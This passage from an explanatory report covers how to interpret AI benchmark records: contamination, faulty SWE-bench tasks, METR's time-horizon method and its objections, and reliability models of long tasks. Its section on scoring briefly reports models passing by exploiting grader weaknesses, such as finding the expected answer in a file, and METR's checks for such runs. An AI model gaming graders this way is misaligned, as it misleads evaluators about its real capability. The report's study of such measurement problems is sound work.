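| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | Program runs tests | 37.3% | 57.9% |
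| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | Program checks the answer | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical replies) | AI model applies a list of criteria | 60.5% | 63.4% |

The largest gains were on tests that a program can grade. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, scores rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%. DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, is an exception to this pattern, since its score rose by little more than a point. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so these results can't prove that grading is the reason.

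*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026), a position paper, collects 28 cases in which systems did well on tests but disappointed in use. A widely used hospital program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed 67% of sepsis cases despite good results in the developer's own validation. Coding assistants that did well on standard tests introduced security weaknesses in nearly 40% of their solutions. These cases show that a good test result can be badly misleading, but they don't show how often this happens with 2026 models, because Mondal and Bhardwaj chose cases of failure and many involve much older or simpler systems.

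### What evidence would decide between them

A model can do well on a benchmark because its training data included the answers, because it was trained on similar tasks, or because it has become more capable in general. New questions can rule out the first explanation. OpenAI tested how well its models turn known software flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, which uses older flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws that became known between June and August 2026. On that test, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

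The perfect score had therefore made the model look much better at handling new flaws than it was, although the new flaws may also have been harder. But Astra led Sol by 33.5 points on the new flaws, compared with 21.5 on the old ones. Memory can't explain the lead on the new flaws, so Astra really had become better at writing such attacks.

A model that sets a record on a hard benchmark might still have improved only at that kind of task. To find out, an evaluator would need a private test of a skill that developers had no reason to train, preferably one that experts grade by judgement. The gains would be general if scores on this test rose along with the public records, while practice would better explain the records if the scores stayed flat. But developers don't disclose everything they train on, so an evaluator can only guess which skills they have neglected.

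Real work is the next best test because it includes many tasks that nobody thought to train for. The steep rise in the best score on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence of general progress than another record in mathematics, even if stronger harnesses contributed to the rise. Astra's modest result on that index, in the same year as its near-perfect scores on other benchmarks, shows that benchmark skill still transfers only partly to real work.

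### Faulty and leaked questions

A record also depends on the quality of the questions. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are coding benchmarks built from real changes to software projects. The model has to write each change itself, and it succeeds if its code passes the tests written for the original change. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro.

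The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision, while five software engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation of it.

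Most of the faults make correct work fail. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions point towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers also found that the tests in 9.4% of the tasks check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

The totals alone show that part of the record score came from tasks that reviewers judged to be broken. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers found faults in all but 482 tasks, so at least 105 passes came from tasks they considered broken. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which lowers the minimum to 56. Some of these passes may represent good work, but others may come from incomplete solutions, lucky guesses or memory of the original code.

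Esposito and Zhang describe how questions lose their value with a simple formula. How well a question separates the leading models depends on its difficulty θ, the capability of the best models *c*, and its exposure *z*, which runs from 0 for an unknown question to 1 for one that developers have fully prepared for:

separating power = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*).

The function φ is highest when a question's difficulty matches the capability of the best models, and falls when the question is much too easy or much too hard. Suppose φ is 1 for a well-matched question and 0.1 for an easy one. A well-matched question with an exposure of 0.6 then has a separating power of 0.4, four times that of an easy question with no exposure. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't keep a benchmark useful. Someone has to keep writing harder questions, and Esposito and Zhang argue that this keeps getting more expensive as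 fewer experts can do it.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, tried to solve both problems by revising its Intelligence Index. On 4 September 2026, it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because the best models had reached its ceiling, and gave more weight to private tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A larger rebuild followed on 28 October. Tests with private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index's weight, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The new coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, combines automatic tests with an AI judge's review, because project maintainers often reject code even when it passes automatic tests. Under Artificial Analysis's methodology, code that fails any essential check scores zero for that task.

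After the index was rebuilt, the gap between the leading model and the best open model, meaning one whose weights are public or soon will be, grew from 3 points to 12. ITHome attributes this to developers of open models tuning them to public questions. But one of the widest gaps is on HLE-Diamond, a public set of 1,000 difficult exam questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the open models, scored 37%. The new index also contains harder and longer tasks, which may explain the wider gap just as well. To isolate the effect of making questions public, the firm would have to compare scores on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

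Keeping a test's tasks private doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. A developer who knows that an index includes tasks with office software can buy thousands of such tasks for training.

### When records rise and usefulness does not

The blogger Zvi concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, and no published measurement seems to test it directly. Hong's trial of office work doesn't settle the matter, because every model in it fell short of Epoch's standard.

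The evidence is better for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and it shows that the pattern Zvi describes can occur. While that model was setting its records, it scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it ranked well below Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and also did worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. However, its hallucination rate, a measure of how readily a model gives false answers, improved from 92% to 51% in Artificial Analysis's tests. A single word such as "usefulness" hides these differences, so a firm should check the tests closest to its own work.

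### How to read a new record

GPT-6 Astra set a record on AutomationBench with 41.4%, against 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. It is a good record to practise interpreting because it has received less attention than the results in mathematics.

1. Find out what the model had to do and who or what judged the result. AutomationBench contains chores that involve several simulated office programs, such as email, spreadsheets and customer records. A program checks whether everything is in the right state at the end. A high score is thus a sign of competence at chores with a clear outcome, not of good judgement.

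2. Check the harness and the rules. In Artificial Analysis's version of the test, a model has at most 50 turns, and it gets no credit for a task if it breaks something it should have left alone. Scores from a more lenient version would not be comparable. Developers may also report the best of several settings, as OpenAI does. A draft of its announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the final version gave 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort.

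3. Look up the cost of the run. OpenAI charges two and a half times as much for Astra's text as for Sol's, and Live Science puts the cost of an average task on the general index at about 75% more. Effort settings matter as well. On the rebuilt index, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task at its lowest setting and $10.04 at its highest, where it scores 23 points more. A buyer who pays for the lowest setting should not expect the record score.

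4. Look for results on questions that the developer could not have seen. Artificial Analysis uses 657 private tasks from AutomationBench, so its result is a useful check on the score that OpenAI published.

5. See what else changed between the two models. Astra also did much better than Sol on the terminal tests, but it fell behind on GDPval-AA. An employer could reasonably try Astra on routine updates to customer records, but would have little reason to expect better reports from it.

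## Read task length as a measure of capability

Models eventually approach the maximum score on even hard benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, instead measures capability in human working time, which is a familiar unit and has no maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

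A 40-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, judged by how long it takes a person, not by how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR turns timings into a horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long, instead of the five hours an ordinary average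 would give.

No single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes. One consists of 66 small steps in software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

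A long task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, since each repair can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Next, the model attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results. Alexander Barry sets out the formula in a March analysis for METR (2026). If a task takes a person the time *t*, the model's chance of success is

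*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))).

This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two as large as the step from one hour to two. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives

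80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Suppose a model attempts tasks of four lengths, ten times each:

| Human time | Passes out of 10 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 9% |

The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *β* that make these passes and failures most probable. The best value of *h* is two hours, because the results are symmetrical around that length. The success rate at one hour is as far above 50% as the rate at four hours is below it, and the same is true of 15 minutes and 16 hours. The best slope is about 1.09, which puts the 80% horizon at about 34 minutes.

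METR's real fit also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. METR groups its tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of four tasks counts as two.

The success rate behind a 50% horizon is an average over different tasks, so a model may reliably pass some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because the method ignores such differences in difficulty.

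The time a task takes humans nevertheless predicted AI success well across METR's tasks. In its announcement, METR (2025) suggested that AI agents often have more trouble stringing together many actions than with the knowledge or skill that a single step requires. Longer tasks have more steps at which an agent can fail.

### How fast the horizon has grown

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR published a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

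The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, and for models released since 2024, it fell from 109 to 89. Part of this apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR considers the new set better but says it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulties.

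| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

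All rows but the last come from the January revision. In March, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to press reports, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) attributes this figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months to the news site The Information, and names GPT-6 Astra as one of these models.

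The two reported figures fit the earlier results. If the horizon was 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it grew about elevenfold in 13 months. That is 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. This comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, also estimates that the best models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Todd derived this figure from Anthropic's internal capability index. Because the figure is extrapolated from a model's general score, it adds little to METR's own test.

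Small differences in doubling time have large effects. In a year, a horizon grows 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days, tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. After the January revision, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Developers could then no longer increase reinforcement learning spending much faster than their total budgets. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than 89 days, but this doesn't show that the slowdown has begun, because the tasks changed again between the two estimates.

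The shape of the curve matters even more for long forecasts. The logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line if the doubling time is constant, but curves upwards if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The reanalysis of METR's data compared four shapes and found that they fit the existing results equally well. A straight line put a 125-year horizon between June 2031 and October 2033, while an upward curve put it between July 2028 and March 2032.

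Kwa thinks some eventual acceleration is plausible. In a January 2026 note for METR, he mentions the argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. But there is little evidence about how strong the acceleration will be. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing this one quantity can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

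### Why the top of the scale is uncertain

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model passes some tasks and fails others. If the invented model had passed all 40 attempts, there would be no best value of *h*, since a longer horizon would always fit slightly better. The best models of early 2026 were close to this situation. Even the enlarged set had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR said in its February 2026 progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less.

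Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, so its apparent jump over its predecessors may have been partly a statistical accident. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

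METR calculates such intervals by drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, fitting the curve again, and repeating this many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results, so it shows how much the horizon depends on the choice of tasks. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons.

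The intervals don't account for errors in the human times. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and used estimates for the others. Barry found that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, just as the highest scorers in a single exam are more likely to have been lucky. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but Barry couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

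A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. About 15% of the tasks in the January set are public. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because the model did so well on the research problems in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry considers the results legitimate because the model is good at this type of problem in general.

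Failures on easy tasks can distort estimates of long time horizons. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks force the fitted curve to slope gently, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. A model may pass by exploiting a weakness in the grading program, for example by finding the expected answer in a file. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. In the invented example, suppose that two of the three passes on four-hour tasks were cheating. Counting those two runs, out of 40 in total, as failures lowers the horizon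 by a quarter, from two hours to about 90 minutes. Such decisions matter most for the longest tasks because there are few of those tasks.

The November update extends the scale, but the human times are still uncertain. METR added tasks that it *estimates* would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). "About a work week" is therefore best read as a rough figure that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

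### Objections to the tasks, the testers and the scoring

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the method provides almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects mainly to the tasks, which he calls contrived. None involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource, as METR acknowledged in the 2025 paper.

Kwa concedes much of this in his January note. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models saw poorly. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. These figures describe models from 2025, but they show why a horizon for software tasks shouldn't be applied to other work. Kwa adds that test designers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but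 might manage within a year or two, which could bias the sample.

One of Kwa's examples is harder to reconcile with the method. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer would need, so longer jobs apparently weren't harder for the model, and Kwa doesn't know why.

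The best defence of the method is that METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the length of task AI can complete differs between them. A forecaster can therefore use the doubling time from software tasks as a first guess for, say, bookkeeping, but has to measure the current task length on bookkeeping tasks.

Witkin also thinks the human testers were too few and too much like METR's own staff. The horizons depend on how long these testers took. Kwa notes that the best engineers would be faster, and that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the estimated task lengths by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts, although a person failing after eight hours suggests that the task takes longer than that.

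In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the testers as a group were faster or slower than usual by as much as individual testers typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

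The trend is this stable because it covers such a wide range. Going from a horizon of three seconds, which Kwa considers possible for GPT-2, to one of 16 hours takes about 14 doublings. If METR's times for the longest tasks were double the true times, it would take only 13, and the doubling time would be about 8% longer.

The recent trend is more sensitive to errors in estimated task length. Suppose the horizon seems to rise from one hour to 16 within a year, which is four doublings at three months each. If the long tasks are half as long as METR thinks, there were only three doublings, at four months each. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham worries about this, because most of the long tasks lack human timings. METR could also be underestimating the growth if the strongest testers took on the hardest tasks, because those tasks would seem shorter than they would be for an average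 tester. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

Automatic scoring is probably the more serious problem for anyone interested in real work. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Kwa explains that this is hard to fix because developers also train on checkable tasks, so a test that doesn't overstate the models' ability would need more realistic tasks than AI companies can build for themselves. The November update includes some tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them.

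Witkin's last objection is that few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes. A model that breaks a program during a test can usually repair it and still pass, whereas an employee who deletes a customer's records may not be able to recover them. Kwa agrees that some work isn't worth automating until a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The objection matters less for work such as testing research ideas, where a failed experiment often wastes only the time needed to rerun it.

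Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, which he considers more important than any one model's horizon. The 2025 paper used that trend to project a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. That date now looks too late if the November reports are right. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, a horizon of one work week in November 2026 would reach one month by early 2028.

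### Why a one-week horizon is not an employee's week

METR's task times come from people who are new to the program they're working on, and someone who knows it may be much faster. An engineer who has looked after a firm's payroll program for years might fix a rounding error in an hour because she knows which file contains the rule and why someone wrote it that way. An outside contractor might need ten hours, most of them spent finding out how the program works. If METR included this repair, it would count as a ten-hour task.

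A model with a ten-hour horizon would thus have an even chance at work that takes this employee an hour. On its website, METR likewise compares its testers to new hires and freelancers and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't cover eight hours of an experienced professional's work. Naam says the gap could be as much as tenfold. At that ratio, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to four hours of an employee's time.

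The ratio must vary from job to job. For a self-contained task, such as writing a small program from a full description, an employee's background knowledge hardly helps, so the ratio could be close to one. It is probably largest for work on old, poorly documented software, or for customers whose wishes nobody has written down. A firm can reduce the ratio by giving the model its manuals, past correspondence and code, but it can't hand over knowledge that exists only in its employees' heads.

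Besides context, reliability and feedback are reasons for caution. On tasks at its 50% horizon, a model fails half the time, and someone has to check which attempts failed. METR's standard tasks also leave out the conversations with colleagues and corrections from managers that are part of an employee's week. Kwa therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with a manager's usual feedback.

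He also warns against assuming that doubling the horizon doubles the share of work AI can take over. A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining mistakes will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. If a supervisor goes from ten interventions of 10 minutes each to five of 20 minutes each, they save no time.

### How the context gap moves a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will have an even chance of completing tasks that take an employee a month, or 167 hours. The reported horizon in November 2026 is about 40 hours, so it has to double log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.1 times. If employees are ten times as fast as METR's testers, the horizon is only four hours when measured in employees' time. That adds log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, for a total of 5.4.

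How long this takes depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Date without the correction | Delay from a tenfold gap | Date with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | 12 months | July 2028 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | 23 months | January 2030 |

Even a tenfold overestimate of the current level delays the forecast date by only a year at the recent pace, and by almost two years at the older pace. Someone who expects fast growth can therefore accept that employees have a large advantage in context and still expect month-long tasks soon. The doubling time also affects the rest of the forecast, so the latest date in the table is two and a half years after the earliest.

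The calculation assumes that the gap stays the same size, so that AI improves equally fast on testers' tasks and employees' tasks. Naam disputes this, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work that the gap is already well over tenfold and growing. If the reported horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, but the horizon in employee time starts at four hours and doubles every five months, the employee horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2029. That is more than half a year later than the corrected forecast, and the delay would be longer for a more distant milestone.

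## Correct for reliability and error correction

A model with a 50% horizon of one work week fails half of its week-long tasks. A firm that needs a correct payroll every month would rather know what length of task the model completes 99% of the time. That length depends on the model's reliability, which is how consistently it succeeds on the kinds of tasks it can do. On long tasks, reliability depends largely on error correction, which means that the model notices its own mistakes and fixes them before they spoil the result.

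### Why repair matters so much on long tasks

In the simplest model of a long task, each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability *e*, the agent catches and repairs a mistake with probability *r*, and a single unrepaired mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then

(1 − *e* × (1 − *r*))^*n*.

For a task of 500 steps with an error rate of 1% per step, the formula gives:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of success |
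|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 95% |

The agent makes five mistakes on average in 500 steps, so it rarely finishes without making one. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, about 99% of its successful runs include at least one repaired mistake.

An agent that never repaired anything could also reach 61%, but it would have to get 99.9% of its steps right instead of 99%. Repairing mistakes is often easier than avoiding them that reliably, because later steps reveal mistakes that were hard to see at the time, such as when a program crashes or two totals that should match don't. Some first attempts will also go wrong however capable the agent is, because the brief is ambiguous and only a file the agent opens later makes clear what it meant.

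Tests of single steps hide these gains. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the number of steps that a model completes with success rate *s* from its accuracy *p* on each step:

number of steps = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it lengthens the task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. The formula behind these step counts leaves out repair. Replacing *p*, the per-step accuracy, with 1 − *e* × (1 − *r*) includes it, where *e* is the per-step error rate and *r* is the share of errors the model repairs.

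Both formulas assume that mistakes are independent, which is rarely true of real work. If the 1% error rate is an average over equal numbers of easy tasks with a 0.1% rate and hard tasks with a 1.9% rate, the agent completes 61% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, so its overall success rate without repair is 30%, not 0.7%.

Dependence can also make things worse. An agent that misreads the brief at step 10 may carry the mistake through the remaining 490 steps, and checking the work against its own notes won't reveal the problem. Retrying may not help much either. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small language models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Three attempts within one run therefore help less than three independent ones.

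### The half-life of an AI agent

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with human working time in place of steps. He assumed a constant hazard, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human time, no matter how far it has come. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the agent has a half-life, which equals its 50% horizon *h*. On a task that takes a person the time *t*,

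chance of success = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

An agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would thus complete a quarter of its two-day tasks. Under the same model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. The model fitted the agents of early 2025 fairly well. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

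People's success rates fell more slowly. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, although Ord notes that mixing strong and weak testers would also produce a slower decline.

The half-life model fails for Claude Opus 4.5, an older AI model. In November 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Under a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 failed far more often on short tasks than its success on long ones would suggest.

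Uneven difficulty can explain this gap. If Opus 4.5 had a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%, its average success rate would be 80% on tasks of 27 minutes and 50% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR found. This would happen even with a constant hazard within every task. A few careless failures on easy tasks could also produce the gap, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6.

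In the invented example, the model completes 98% of the easier 27-minute tasks but only 54% of the harder ones. Its 99% horizon on the easier tasks is about 16 minutes. An employer that can tell the easier tasks from the harder ones could safely delegate many short tasks that it would keep if it relied on the overall 80% horizon.

### What the data can't show about 99% reliability

METR's S-shaped curve and Ord's half-life model can agree about the 50% horizon and still disagree widely about high reliability. If the S-shaped curve passes through both measured horizons of Opus 4.5, the two models give these task lengths:

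| Success rate | METR's S-shaped curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The S-shaped curve predicts lower success rates than a constant hazard does for short tasks, but higher rates for long ones. For a 16-hour task, it predicts a 33% success rate, compared with 10% under a constant hazard.

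Both 99% horizons are extrapolated rather than measured. An evaluator would need about 300 successes and no failures to be 95% confident that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time. Most of these successes would have to come from different tasks, because repeating one task shows little about the others. Few tests come close to this, so a claim about 99% reliability usually depends on the choice of curve.

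Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by a new analysis that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*).

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The best-fitting *k* was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The Weibull curve fits METR's data almost as well as METR's own curve, but its 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

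This uncertainty can shift a forecast by more than a year and a half. The value of *k* hardly changed between model generations, and the 80% horizon had been doubling at almost the same pace as the 50% horizon. If the shape of the curve stays fixed, the 99% horizon reaches any given length a fixed number of doublings after the 50% horizon does. At the recently reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that delay is 22 months with a constant hazard and 41 months with the S-shaped curve fitted to Opus 4.5.

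The overall hazard can fall without agents becoming safer the longer they work on a task, so the data don't show that they do. In the invented mixture of easy and hard tasks, the hazard falls because the tasks that survive the first hour are mostly the easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the overall hazard can fall even when the hazard within each task rises.

Zhao learns more by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard within each task is constant, requiring two successes instead of one has the same effect on the curve as doubling every task's length. A smaller effect points to a rising hazard, as would happen if mistakes accumulated. In METR's older data, the effect was smaller for all five leading models. In the newer data, it was smaller for nine out of ten, but for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people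 doing. The result also depends on assumptions that Zhao can't verify from the data, such as that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. These runs provide weak evidence for a rising hazard and no good evidence for a falling one.

In an analysis that Zhao cites, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If that ratio holds for the newest models, a 40-hour horizon shrinks to about 17 hours for a buyer who wants four successes in a row.

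### Do mistakes breed more mistakes?

A horizon shows whether an agent succeeded, but not what it did after making a mistake. To study that, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list that pairs common words with numbers. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the word's number, and adds that number to a running total.

Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. The decline wasn't just from carrying forward a wrong total, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had.

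The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. This is probably because pretraining teaches models to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a text full of mistakes tends to continue with more.

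Models that reason before they answer did much better. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432.

Telling models to check their earlier work was not a reliable fix. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks soon filled the context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

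Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that performance fell by 10% to 42% after models saw one earlier mistake in a conversation, and by 24% to 62% after five. Models often repeated the mistake they had seen, and models that performed better to begin with were not clearly more resistant. Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models on one simple task, but that protection may not extend to other models or tasks.

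### Do newer models repair what went wrong?

Adding up numbers changes nothing outside the conversation, but an agent that works in a database or a client's files can leave mistakes there that remain until someone corrects them. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested how newer models handle such mistakes.

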